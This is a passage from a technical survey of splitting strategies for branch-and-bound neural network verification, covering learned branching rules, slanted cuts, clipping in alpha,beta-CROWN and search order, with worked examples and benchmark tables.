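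Davis and colleagues also reuse the limits that the trials give for other neurons. If a neuron's input has lower limit l₁ in one branch and l₂ in the other, the smaller of the two is valid for the whole subproblem, because the branches together cover it. The same holds for the two halves of a box. For example, the linear program gives a lower limit of −½ for the earlier neuron that receives ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], but a trial cut at x = 0 gives a lower limit of 0 on both halves. The verifier can therefore treat the neuron as stable on the whole box, even if it then cuts a different input. In Marabou, this reuse shortened the average time on NN4Sys from 148 to 115 seconds but did not change the number of problems solved on NAP.

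### Learning from strong branching

Another way to save time on trials is to run them in advance and train a model to predict their results. Lu and Kumar did this with a graph neural network, a model that computes a list of numbers for each node of a graph from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Their graph has a node for each input, hidden neuron and output of the network being verified, and its edges carry that network's weights. The model passes information forward and backward through the layers, then scores every candidate split.

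Its training target is the improvement that each split actually achieved. If the parent has bound L < 0 and the children have bounds L₁ and L₂, the target is

m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

The measure m is 0 if neither child's bound improves and 1 if both bounds reach zero. Gains above zero don't count, because a child with a positive bound is already verified. In the two-input example, m is 1 for cutting x₁ and 0.5 for cutting x₂, so this measure also ranks x₁ first.

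The design can score inputs as well as neurons, but Lu and Kumar tested only neuron splits. They compared the model with BaBSR, a hand-written rule that estimates every neuron's effect in one backward pass. The properties concerned image classifiers, and the model had trained only on easy properties of the smallest network:

| Test set | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, learned | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, learned |
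|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy properties | 579 | 286 | 545 | 273 |
| Medium properties | 1,405 | 583 | 1,370 | 592 |
| Hard properties | 2,494 | 995 | 3,128 | 1,577 |
| Wider network | 843 | 387 | 4,137 | 2,368 |
| Deeper network | 417 | 209 | 4,016 | 2,309 |

Lu and Kumar sorted the properties by difficulty, measured by how long BaBSR took on each. This may exaggerate the model's advantage on the hard properties. It favours BaBSR on the easy ones, but the model still needed only half as many branches and half the time there.

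After a poor choice, a learned rule is likely to make the same one again, because a child's features resemble its parent's. Lu and Kumar therefore measure m after each split and switch to a hand-written rule when m falls below a threshold. They can also use these cases to adjust the model during the proof. On the hard properties, this adjustment lowered the share of timeouts from 22% to 18%, while BaBSR timed out on 41%. An input-splitting verifier could use the same check with any rule, since it computes both children's bounds anyway.

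### Learning from the size of the search tree

Strong branching looks only one step ahead, so a model that imitates it has the same limitation. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, instead used reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards or penalties for its own decisions. At each step, their program receives each neuron's limits, its scores under existing rules, and the depth of the search. It then chooses which neuron to split and which case to examine first. Training from scratch produced no gain, so they first trained the program to imitate existing rules in Marabou and then let it improve through its own runs.

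The penalty for a split is the number of splits in the subtree below it, divided by the maximum possible, which is 2^k − 1 for k undecided neurons. This makes penalties comparable across depths, but it may make them too small to be useful. With 50 undecided neurons, the divisor is about 10¹⁵, so a subtree of ten splits and one of a million both get penalties near zero. The program may therefore have learned much of its skill by imitation.

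Swisa and Katz tested the learned rule on ACAS Xu with a one-hour limit, training on about 5% of the queries. On properties 1 to 4, it solved 147 of 170 instances, while the best existing rule solved 145. Its average time was 693 seconds, 10% less than that of the fastest existing rule. On 2,970 robustness queries for a single network, it reduced timeouts from 144 to 122 and the average time by 6%. Training took about two hours for each set. The time saved makes up for the training time after roughly 90 queries on the first set and 350 on the second, so training the rule makes sense only for someone who verifies many related properties.

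Learned rules save less time when there are few inputs to choose from. With 300 unstable neurons, strong branching needs 600 trial bounds per split, and a model that predicts which neuron it would choose avoids nearly all of them. With five inputs, strong branching needs only ten trial bounds, which add about 5% to the time per split if they are as fast as assumed earlier. A learned rule for inputs would have to choose better splits than these one-step trials do to reduce the running time much further.

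*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) presents Charon, a verifier with a learned rule for splitting inputs. The developers tuned the rule's few parameters on 12 robustness properties of an ACAS Xu network, using Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each test is slow. The rule uses a short list of features, such as the distance between the centre of the box and x*, the point an optimizer returns when it searches the box for a counterexample. It chooses both which input to split and where to cut, placing the cut somewhere between the centre and x* instead of always at the midpoint.

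## Cuts that are not parallel to an input axis

All the rules so far cut a box at one value of one input. A first-layer neuron, however, switches between inactive and active where its weighted sum of the inputs is zero. If two or more inputs have nonzero weights, this boundary runs through the box at a slant, so cuts parallel to an axis can only approximate it with smaller and smaller boxes.

### A network that halving never settles

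Hjort and Rezine illustrate the problem with a network that computes the larger of two inputs:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), with x and y in [0, 1]

The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1, which is true. The first neuron is active on the whole box, but the second is unstable because y − x ranges from −1 to 1. The linear upper bound on the second neuron's output is ½(y − x + 1), so the verifier bounds the network's output above by ½(x + y + 1), which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1.

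Halving both inputs gives four squares, and three of them pass. The fourth touches the corner (1, 1) and still crosses the diagonal y = x, so the second neuron remains unstable there. A square of width w at that corner has a bound of 1 + w/2, which approaches 1 as w shrinks but always stays above it. Cutting only x also leaves the bound above 1. With x in [1 − 2⁻ⁿ, 1] and y in [0, 1], the bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

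A single cut along y = x is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the output equals y on one side of the cut and x on the other, and neither x nor y exceeds 1.

The loop runs forever only because the margin is exactly zero. If the limit were 1.001, halving the widest input would finish after 53 subproblems, since just one corner causes trouble. A slanted boundary is more expensive when f is close to zero along its whole length. Take

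f(x, y) = ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x) + 0.001

on the same box, where the two ReLUs are separate neurons. The true value is 0.001 everywhere, but a square of width w on the diagonal gets a bound of 0.001 − w/2, even with the best lower slope. The verifier therefore has to cover the diagonal with 512 squares, which takes 3,067 subproblems, and halving the margin doubles that number. Cutting along y = x takes 3.

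### How DCut makes a slanted cut

Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, treats each region as follows:

1. Bound every neuron's input from below and from above by linear functions of the network's inputs.
2. Stop if the resulting bounds prove the property. Otherwise, test the midpoint of the current input limits as a possible counterexample.
3. Choose an unstable neuron. DCut works backward from the output, scores each neuron by its limits and weights, and takes the one with the highest score.
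4. Cut the region where that neuron's linear functions are zero.
5. For each part, change to coordinates in which the cut is parallel to an axis, and find the limits of the new coordinates with linear programs.
6. Compute new bounds for each part, keep any earlier limit on a neuron that is tighter, and repeat.

The change of coordinates is necessary because bound propagation starts from a box, and a slanted cut leaves a part that isn't one. In the example, DCut replaces x and y by

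p = (y − x)/√2 and q = (x + y)/√2.

In the new coordinates, the cut is p = 0. DCut adds a linear layer in front of the network to convert them back to x and y, so the usual propagation method works unchanged.

On the part where y ≥ x, the linear programs give p in [0, 1/√2] and q in [0, √2]. Their only variables are the network's inputs, and their only constraints are the sides of the original box and the cuts made so far. For ACAS Xu they have five variables, whereas the linear programs that the shadow-price rule uses also contain hidden neurons. But DCut needs ten of these small programs for every part of an ACAS Xu input region, because it computes a lower and an upper limit for each of the five coordinates.

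The part is a triangle of area ½, but the new box that encloses it in p and q has area 1, the same as the original square. The bound on the output over this box is still 1.5, so the change of coordinates has not yet tightened the bound.

DCut therefore always computes the bounds again in the original coordinates, with the chosen neuron marked as active. The output becomes x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1, so this part passes. The other part passes in the same way.

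Ordinary neuron splitting would be enough for the proof in this example, without new coordinates, because the proof only needs the neuron's state. The new coordinates help when other neurons depend on a similar combination of inputs. Suppose the network also had a neuron with input y − x + 0.1. In the original coordinates its range is [−0.9, 1.1], but on the part with p ≥ 0 the range is [0.1, 1.1], so this neuron becomes stable as well. DCut can reuse that limit in all later subproblems inside the part.

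### Why a cut can produce three parts

In the first layer, a neuron's two linear functions coincide with its actual input, so the boundary is exact and there are two parts. In deeper layers the two functions usually differ, because earlier unstable neurons contribute relaxation error. DCut then knows only that the neuron is

- active where the lower function is at least 0;
- inactive where the upper function is at most 0;
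- in an unknown state where the lower function is below 0 and the upper one above it.

For example, let h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and let a neuron in the next layer have the input h − ¼. With parallel lines, h lies between ½x and ½(x + 1), so the neuron's input lies between ½x − ¼ and ½x + ¼. The neuron is certainly active for x ≥ ½ and certainly inactive for x ≤ −½. It remains unstable for −½ < x < ½, which includes the true boundary, x = ¼.

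The middle part still helps, because the relaxation of h is tighter there. When DCut bounds [−½, ½] again, the uncertain stretch shrinks to [0, ½]. On that stretch h equals x, so the next cut falls exactly at ¼. DCut uses a linear program to check whether each of the three parts is empty and skips those that are.

The procedure is sound because the three parts together cover the region. But Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that it finishes. Whether it does depends on how tight the bounds are and which neurons the verifier chooses.

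A verifier that applies three-way cuts to p neurons at once can produce up to 3ᵖ parts. *BernBRS* avoids this by nesting the cuts. For each chosen neuron, it sets a narrow central interval using the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values at random sample points. Each cut splits off two outer parts, and the next neuron divides only the middle part that remains. This gives at most 2p + 1 parts, or 11 instead of 243 for five neurons.

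### The test on ACAS Xu

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, which halves the input with the largest smear. They ran both on a 16-core processor and give detailed results for properties 1 and 3:

| Property | Instances | DCut needed fewer subproblems | DCut's proved subproblems had a lower average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 86.36% | 22.72% |
| 3 | 39 | 100% | 87.17% |
| All properties | – | 93.53% | 45.82% |

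The reduction was sometimes very large. On one instance of property 1, DCut finished after proving 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal after proving 621,592, about 35 times as many. On one instance of property 3, DCut proved 64 subproblems and ReluVal proved 33,000.

Yet DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the instances, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. DCut took less than 10 seconds on 90.62% of the instances and averaged 0.69 seconds on those. Better cuts can save little time on such easy problems. The longest run took 145.65 seconds.

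Slanted cuts reduced the average depth less often than they reduced the number of subproblems. Hjort and Rezine suggest that these cuts settle some parts early and leave the hard ones, which raises the average. They also suspect that their rule for choosing the neuron sometimes leads to poor progress.

The boxes ReluVal proved were concentrated at certain depths, while DCut's were spread more evenly. The max(x, y) network shows how this concentration can arise. When the verifier halves the corner square along x, neither half passes. After it also cuts both halves along y, three of the four pieces pass.

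The comparison is hard to interpret because ReluVal dates from 2018. DCut is built on ReluVal's code but takes its linear relaxation from Neurify, a later verifier by largely the same researchers. DCut's advantage may therefore come partly from tighter bounds and partly from reusing limits. The comparison doesn't include a version of DCut with the same relaxation and ordinary halving, which would separate these effects.

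DCut did best on property 3, where the smear rule does poorly. In Durand's tests on that property, ReCIPH, which cuts parallel to the axes, needed a thirteenth as many subproblems as the smear rule. So the results show that slanted cuts can work well in a complete verifier, but not that they beat the best rules for choosing an input. Hjort and Rezine propose combining slanted cuts with α,β-CROWN or Marabou, and expect the largest benefit for properties that depend on strong correlations between inputs.

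### The partition that removes all relaxation error

Using DCut requires choosing which neuron's boundary to cut along first. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice for networks with one hidden layer. The bounds in the paper come from a linear program that encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle.

They first show that a finite partition can make the bound exact. Suppose hidden neuron i has the input wᵢ·x, where any constant is the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. Cutting the region along wᵢ·x = 0 for every neuron i makes every neuron stable within each part, so the linear program finds the true minimum of f there. For the max(x, y) network, this takes a single cut along y = x.

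A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of states, but many of them correspond to no point in the region. For example, 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations, but their 50 hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million parts, which could still mean a lot of linear programs for a single layer.

Ideally, a verifier cuts along only a few boundaries, the ones that reduce the error most. Anderson and colleagues prove that choosing these boundaries is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of picking K sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. They build a network with one first-layer neuron for each set and one second-layer neuron for each element, and connect the two if the element belongs to the set. Each element adds 1/16 to the final bound if it belongs to any set whose neuron the verifier leaves uncut, no matter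 how many such sets contain it. Choosing the best K neurons to leave uncut therefore means finding the K sets with the smallest union.

The paper also describes finding the single best neuron as NP-hard, but its proof covers only choosing a set of neurons. For a single cut, the verifier can find the best neuron in polynomial time by trying every neuron and solving two linear programs for each.

### The closed-form rule

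To avoid even those trials, Anderson and colleagues minimize an upper limit on the error instead of the error itself. The rule they use in practice cuts along the boundary of the neuron with the largest

cᵢ · uᵢ|lᵢ| / (uᵢ + |lᵢ|),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the neuron's input and f contains the neuron's output with weight −cᵢ. Neurons with a negative cᵢ score zero.

The fraction is the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, so the score measures how much error the upper line can add to the bound on f. For example, a neuron with limits [−4, 12] has a gap of 3. If its output enters f with weight −2, its score is 6. The rule uses only the limits and the output weights, and its running time grows linearly with the number of neurons.

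The derivation assumes a single hidden layer, exact limits and cuts that follow a neuron's boundary. But the theorem's full formula doesn't justify this score under those assumptions. It multiplies cᵢ|lᵢ|/(uᵢ + |lᵢ|) by

uᵢ − min(Dᵢ, uᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the size of the neuron's weight vector times the diameter of the region. Dᵢ is an upper limit on how much the neuron's input can vary. If lᵢ and uᵢ are exact, the input really does vary by uᵢ + |lᵢ|, so Dᵢ is at least uᵢ and the factor is zero for every unstable neuron. The full formula then ranks all neurons equally.

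Anderson and colleagues obtain the practical score by treating Dᵢ as small, which it cannot be in this case. The score therefore lacks the optimality that the theorem suggests, but it is still a sensible heuristic because cutting along the neuron's boundary removes exactly the gap it measures.

The experiments used classifiers with one hidden layer for breast cancer data, handwritten digits and small colour images. For every combination of perturbation size and number of cuts, the rule certified at least as many inputs as filtered smart branching. The largest differences were about 10 percentage points for the cancer data and 20 for the two image sets. Each network was tested on only 15 inputs, so 20 points correspond to three images.

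After each cut, the pseudocode for these experiments continues with the part that has the worse bound and never returns to the other one. It reports success if the last two parts pass, even if an earlier part is still undecided. If the program did the same, some of the certified inputs were not proved robust.

For deeper networks, the rule needs a weight cᵢ for neurons that don't feed the output directly. Anderson and colleagues run the network on the unperturbed input and, in each layer, assign c = −1 to the neuron with the largest output, 1 to the neuron with the second-largest and 0 to the rest. Since negative weights score zero, at most one neuron per layer gets a nonzero score, so the rule excludes most of the possible cuts.

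A single cut also improves the bound less as the network gets deeper. Anderson and colleagues tested random networks with 5 inputs and 10 neurons in each hidden layer. One cut improved the bound by 31% with one hidden layer, by 3% with two, and by practically zero with three to six. These are individual random networks, but the result is consistent with relaxation error accumulating from layer to layer, so that removing one neuron's share changes little. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why slanted cuts help than for choosing the first cut in a network with six hidden layers, such as those of ACAS Xu.

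### Enumerating the linear regions

In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) compute the exact partition for networks with several layers. Their method goes through the neurons one at a time and keeps a list of linear constraints on the input. For each neuron, a solver checks whether the constraints allow the active state, the inactive state or both. If both are possible, the method copies the list and continues with one state in each copy. Each finished list describes one linear region of the network. A solver then checks the property on each region.

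The partition doesn't depend on the output requirement, so one enumeration can serve many properties on the same input region. Whether it saves time for a single property varied a great deal:

| Network | Seconds without partition | Seconds to enumerate regions | Seconds to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection, 5 × 5 pixels | 132 | 0.86 | 23.7 |
| Obstacle detection, 7 × 7 pixels | over 10,000 | 15.4 | 1,393 |
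| Product of 4 numbers, largest version | 5.43 | 13.1 | 0.71 |
| Product of 7 numbers, smallest version | 0.047 | 227 | 16.8 |

The partition saved time on both obstacle detectors. It always increased the total time on the multiplication networks, even where checking the regions was faster than checking the whole network. The two groups also used different solvers, a general logic solver for the obstacle detectors and the optimizer Gurobi for the multiplication networks. Gurobi solved the original problems so quickly that the partition could usually save little time.

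All these networks are tiny. The larger obstacle detector has about 36 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The number of regions was often one or two orders of magnitude below a known theoretical limit, but still appeared to grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also drew 10,000 random inputs and found that, in some networks, very few regions contained almost 70% of them. Checking those regions first would cover most of the inputs quickly, but a complete proof must also cover the rest. DCut avoids enumerating all the regions because it stops cutting a part as soon as the bound is good enough.

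### Where along an input to cut

A less drastic change is to keep the cut parallel to an axis but move it away from the midpoint. *Closing the Loop* describes halving as the typical input split. One reason to halve an input's range is that it makes the wider of the two parts as narrow as possible.

Anderson and colleagues derive a result of this kind for semidefinite relaxations, which are usually tighter than linear ones but take longer to solve. Such a relaxation is exact when its solution matrix has rank 1. They show that a measure of the solution's distance from rank 1 is at most a quarter of the sum, over all inputs, of the squared width of each input's widest part. If the verifier divides one input's range into a given number of parts, this limit is smallest when the parts are equal. The result concerns a worst case for networks with one hidden layer, so cutting at another position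 may still give a better bound on a particular network.

The accompanying rule for choosing which input to cut is less convincing. It picks the input whose lower or upper bound has the largest absolute value, so it would cut an input in [99, 100] before one in [−5, 5].

The midpoint can be a poor place to cut when a neuron switches between inactive and active elsewhere. For example, a verifier might need to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) − x + 0.1 is positive on [−1, 2], using a lower bound of slope 0 for the ReLU. Cutting at 0 makes the neuron stable on both sides and completes the proof in 3 subproblems, counting the original. Repeated halving needs 11, with cuts at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and 0.03125.

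In a larger network, hundreds of neurons may switch at different points along an input, and for most of them the switching point also depends on the other inputs, so no single cut position suits them all. Moving the cut close to one side also leaves a part almost as large as the original box. A verifier can limit this risk by keeping every cut a minimum distance from both sides, so that each cut shrinks the input's range by at least a fixed fraction.

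Charon, the verifier with a learned splitting rule, moves its cuts away from the midpoint. It learns which input to split and where to cut it together, so we can't tell from its overall performance how much the position of the cut contributes.

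## Discarding proved parts of a box, batching and search order

A verifier usually computes a linear bound f(x) ≥ a·x + b for each box but checks only the bound's lowest value on the box. If that value is negative, the verifier splits the box and throws the bound away. Yet a·x + b may be positive on most of the box, which proves that f is positive there too. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound to discard this proved part, a step called clipping. Clipping works with any splitting rule and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

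### Shrinking a box with a bound that failed

Any counterexample has f(x) ≤ 0, so it also satisfies a·x + b ≤ 0. The undecided part of the box is the set of its points that satisfy this second inequality. This part usually has a slanted edge, but bound propagation needs a box, so relaxed clipping computes the smallest box that contains the undecided part.

Take an input i with aᵢ > 0. In the undecided part,

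aᵢxᵢ ≤ −b − Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼxⱼ.

This allows the largest xᵢ when every other term aⱼxⱼ is as small as possible. The bound reaches its lowest value L at the same values of the other inputs, together with xᵢ = lᵢ. The right-hand side is then aᵢlᵢ − L, so

xᵢ ≤ lᵢ + |L|/aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same argument gives xᵢ ≥ uᵢ − |L|/|aᵢ|. In both cases, the remaining range of input i has width at most |L|/|aᵢ|. Clipping therefore shortens the range of input i only if its smart branching score, |aᵢ|wᵢ, is larger than |L|.

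An earlier example shows the effect in two dimensions. The function was f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 3.5 + ReLU(x₁) − x₁, with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−3, 3]. The linear bound x₂ − x₁ + 3.5 has L = −0.5, so each input keeps a width of 0.5:

- x₂ ≤ −3 + 0.5 = −2.5;
- x₁ ≥ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The area of the box falls from 12 to 0.25. x₁ is now always positive, so the neuron is active and f = x₂ + 3.5 ≥ 0.5. The second bound completes the proof without any split, whereas smart branching alone took 7 subproblems.

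Clipping has no effect if the lower bound is too far below zero. In the ten-neuron version of this example, L is −9.5 and the largest score is 6, so clipping removes nothing from the original box. It starts to shorten the range of x₂ only after splits along other inputs raise L above −6.

This condition is harder to meet with many inputs. The value of a·x + b varies across the box by the sum of all the scores. If n inputs have equal scores, clipping works only when |L| is less than 1/n of that sum, which is 1/5 for ACAS Xu and 1/784 for a small image. Zhou and colleagues note that relaxed clipping can become less effective when there are very many inputs.

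### Why clipping works better after the split

The verifier can clip a box before splitting it, or split it first and then clip each half with the parent's bound. That bound is valid on both halves, but its minimum is usually higher on one of them, so clipping removes more.

Suppose f ≥ x + y − 1.2 on the square where x and y range over [0, 1]. Here L = −1.2, so clipping could only remove values of x or y above 1.2, and the square has none. If the verifier splits the square at x = 0.5, the bound's lowest value on the right half is −0.7, so clipping limits y to at most 0.7 and removes 30% of that half. If the lowest value on a half is positive, the verifier can discard that half without computing a new bound.

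An advantage of clipping before splitting is that the split then falls in the middle of the clipped box. With the bound x + y − 0.6, clipping first leaves a square of side 0.6, and halving it gives two boxes of area 0.18. Splitting first leaves boxes of area 0.30 and 0.01, so the total area is smaller but the largest box is larger. Clipping both before and after the split would leave areas of 0.18 and 0.09 and take only a few more multiplications.

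Moving the clipping step after the split reduced the number of subproblems by 15% to 28% on three benchmarks, but it reduced running time by only about 1% to 2%.

### Properties with several inequalities

Some properties hold if at least one of several inequalities holds. ACAS Xu property 3, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" not be the best option, which is true if any of the four other options has a lower score. A counterexample must violate all four inequalities, so the verifier can clip the box with all four linear bounds.

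The order of clipping can change the resulting box. Suppose two bounds limit the undecided part of the unit square to x ≤ 0.5 and y ≤ x. Applying the first and then the second gives y ≤ 0.5, but the reverse order leaves y ≤ 1. By default, Clip-and-Verify applies every bound to the original box in parallel, which is faster but also leaves y ≤ 1 here.

If a property requires all its inequalities to hold, a counterexample may violate just one, so the verifier must clip separately for each inequality. Zhou and colleagues describe using the bounds jointly in this case too, which could discard real counterexamples if taken literally. This may be a notation error, because benchmark files usually describe the violation instead of the property.

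### Complete clipping

Relaxed clipping loses precision because it encloses the undecided part in a box. Suppose f ≥ x + y − 0.9 on the unit square, and a hidden neuron has the input x + y − 1. Relaxed clipping leaves x and y in [0, 0.9]. The neuron's input ranges from −1 to 0.8 over this box, so the neuron remains unstable. But x + y ≤ 0.9 throughout the undecided part, so the input is at most −0.1 and the neuron is inactive.

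Complete clipping finds such limits by bounding each neuron subject to the constraint itself. For any multiplier β ≥ 0,

x + y − 1 ≤ x + y − 1 − β(x + y − 0.9)

on the undecided part, because the expression in brackets is zero or negative there. The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum on the square is easy to find. It is 1 for β = 0, −0.1 for β = 1 and 0.8 for β = 2. All three are valid upper limits, and −0.1 is the best possible.

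With n inputs, the best β is either zero or a value at which some input's coefficient becomes zero, so the verifier has to sort at most n candidates. If there are several constraints, it adjusts their multipliers one at a time. This may not find the best limit, but any nonnegative multipliers give a valid one.

Complete clipping avoids the linear programs that took up much of the running time of DCut, the verifier with slanted cuts. On one ACAS Xu instance, a round of complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the Gurobi solver, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about equally accurate.

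Complete clipping still takes much longer than relaxed clipping, and its memory use grows with the product of the numbers of boxes, neurons and constraints. So when many neurons are unstable, Clip-and-Verify refines only those with the largest estimated effect on the output.

### What clipping gained

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks that it solves by input splitting: ACAS Xu, NN4Sys and lsnc (a set of learned controllers whose stability the verifier must prove). "Reordered" means clipping after the split.

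| Benchmark | Version | Subproblems | Seconds | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7,154,387 | 280.51 | 138 |
| | Relaxed | 3,124,100 | 151.37 | 139 |
| | Relaxed, reordered | 2,557,715 | 150.25 | 139 |
| | Complete | 1,533,068 | 168.57 | 139 |
| NN4Sys | No clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,580.66 | 194 |
| | Relaxed | 2,691,750 | 1,193.89 | 194 |
| | Relaxed, reordered | 2,300,894 | 1,166.08 | 194 |
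| | Complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846.06 | 194 |
| lsnc | No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115.27 | 40 |
| | Relaxed | 92,402,227 | 99.12 | 40 |
| | Relaxed, reordered | 66,412,652 | 98.42 | 40 |
| | Complete | 5,334,421 | 84.30 | 40 |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems but was fastest only on lsnc. On NN4Sys it halved the number of subproblems compared with no clipping, but each subproblem took nearly four times as long.

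Almost all the time saved on ACAS Xu came from two instances. The verifier timed out on instance 65 without clipping and solved it in 7.7 seconds with reordered relaxed clipping. On instance 73, the time fell from 19.2 to 2.6 seconds and the number of subproblems from 5,474,527 to 229,755. On the remaining instances, the average number of subproblems fell from 12,615 to 6,468, but the average time stayed at 1.03 seconds.

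The times for individual instances suggest that the total of 280.51 seconds includes about 120 seconds for the timeout. If so, reordered relaxed clipping saved only about 11% of the time on the instances that both versions solved. The subproblem total without clipping seems to leave out instance 65, so the table understates how much clipping reduced the number of subproblems. On the instances that both versions solved, the reduction was about 84%.

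Clipping saved far more time on three harder control tasks. Each concerns a learned controller and a Lyapunov function V, a number that should fall as the system approaches its target state. The property covers only states in a large box for which V lies in a narrow band, such as 0.2 to 0.20001. The verifier must therefore prove that every state either lies outside the band or meets the requirement, so linear bounds on V can help to clip the box as well. Zhou and colleagues give these times in their conference slides, with a limit of three days:

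| Task | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | over 3 days | 58 hours | 22 hours |
| Same drone, larger region | over 3 days | over 3 days | 29 hours |

Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on cartpole*, a page that collects published results, lists 54.3 million subproblems for the cart without clipping and 2.4 million with complete clipping. The first drone task took 1.1 billion subproblems even with complete clipping. Complete clipping is worth its extra computation on such long searches because tighter neuron limits can prevent many later splits.

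### Bounding thousands of boxes at once

Clipping halved the number of subproblems on the easier ACAS Xu instances but did not reduce the running time. Fixed overhead, such as starting the program, probably explains part of this, and parallel hardware explains some of the rest.

Backward bound propagation repeatedly multiplies a row of coefficients by a weight matrix. Different boxes need different relaxations, but they share the same weights, so the verifier can stack the rows for many boxes into one matrix and multiply it by the weight matrix in a single operation. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units, so on a small network a thousand rows may take little longer than one.

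Li and colleagues describe a procedure in which the verifier takes a batch of boxes from a stack, bounds them all and returns the two halves of every undecided box to the stack. Alberti's *Support alpha-beta-CROWN configuration files* includes a configuration for ACAS Xu with a batch size of 1,000.

The first batches can't be full because the search starts with one box and each round can at most double the number. The first ten rounds process at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 boxes, while the next ten can process 10,000. In a small proof, the time therefore depends more on the depth of the tree than on the number of boxes.

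There are two ways to use the idle capacity:

- **Cut several inputs at once.** Dividing each of five inputs into four parts gives 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes immediately. Many of these cuts may be unnecessary, but the verifier skips about ten nearly empty rounds.
- **Try every cut near the top of the tree.** With five inputs, 64 boxes have 640 candidate halves, which fit in one batch.

Once the batches are full, each trial bound takes the place of another box, so trying every cut becomes slow again. Rules that run outside the graphics processor slow the search even more. On ACAS Xu instance 73 without clipping, the verifier processed a box every 3.5 microseconds on average. A rule that needed 0.1 milliseconds of separate computation per split would add about 270 seconds to that 19-second search.

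This favours rules that need only a few operations per box. For example, the α,β-CROWN developers' settings for ACAS Xu, which MathWorks reproduces, halve the widest input.

### Which box to examine next

The order in which a verifier examines boxes doesn't affect the size of a completed proof if each box's bound and cut depend only on that box. The verifier then splits a box exactly when its bound fails, and always in the same place, so every order produces the same tree, and a proof has to cover all of it. Clipping doesn't change this, because each half inherits only its own parent's bound.

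Search order can matter if a result in one part of the tree affects choices elsewhere, as with the rule that Lu and Kumar adjust during the proof.

Memory use depends heavily on the search order. A depth-first search takes the newest box next, so at depth 30 it stores at most 31 boxes, or about 31,000 with batches of 1,000. A breadth-first search finishes each level before starting the next, so it may have to store 2³⁰ boxes, which is about a billion. With six inputs and single-precision numbers, the limits of those boxes alone would take up about 52 gigabytes.

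For a false property, the search order determines how soon the verifier finds a counterexample. Suppose the left half of a box satisfies the property but takes a million subproblems to prove, while the right half contains a violation that a few dozen subproblems would find. A depth-first search that starts on the left solves a million unnecessary subproblems first. If f touches zero at a point on the left without falling below it, the search may never reach the right half. A breadth-first search does not get stuck on the left, but it may examine many boxes before it gets deep enough to find the violation.

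Another option is to take the box with the lowest bound first, though a low bound may only reflect a loose relaxation, especially on a large box. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) therefore ranks subproblems by both their bound and their depth. A negative bound deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real violation, since earlier splits have removed some of the relaxation error.

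The verifier Oliva has a greedy version that always takes the highest-ranked subproblem. A second version sometimes takes lower-ranked ones, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 problems with five image classifiers, Oliva's largest speedups over existing verifiers were 25-fold on handwritten digits and 80-fold on small colour images. It was particularly efficient on false properties.

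Oliva splits neurons, so these results may not carry over to input splitting. Depth is a weaker guide for input splitting, because cutting an input that has no effect on f makes the tree deeper without reducing the error. The gain would probably be smaller in α,β-CROWN, whose initial gradient search finds many counterexamples before any split. With batches of 1,000, the exact ranking matters less, since the verifier examines the 1,000 top-ranked boxes together.

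Clipping also affects which points the verifier should test in each box. If clipping has shortened at least three inputs, the midpoint of the new box always lies in the part that the bound has already proved, so testing it can't reveal a counterexample. Between the corner where the linear bound a·x + b is lowest and the midpoint, each shortened input raises the bound by |L|/2, so three of them raise it from L, its value at that corner, to at least |L|/2. The lowest corner, which DPNeurifyFV tests, could still be a counterexample.

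## When to split inputs and when to split neurons

The rules so far all cut the input region. A verifier can instead keep the input box and fix the state of an unstable neuron. DCut's slanted cuts are similar, but they produce a new box on each side of the neuron's boundary, while ordinary neuron splitting keeps the old box and adds the boundary as a constraint.

### Fixing a neuron's state

Suppose an unstable neuron has the input z. Neuron splitting replaces the problem with two subproblems:

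- in one, z ≥ 0 and the neuron's output is exactly z;
- in the other, z ≤ 0 and the output is exactly 0.

Neither subproblem needs a relaxation for this neuron. N unstable neurons have at most 2^N combinations of states, so the tree has at most 2^(N+1) − 1 subproblems. Once the verifier has fixed every neuron's state, the network is linear and a linear program finds the exact minimum.

The added constraint can matter as much as the removed relaxation. Take the steering-angle network again, with f = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y) + 3, x in [4, 6] and y in [−4, 0]. Only the first neuron is unstable, so there are two cases:

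| First neuron | f | Minimum on the whole box | Minimum where the constraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 2x + 3y ≥ 0 | x + 2y + 3 | −1 | 1 |
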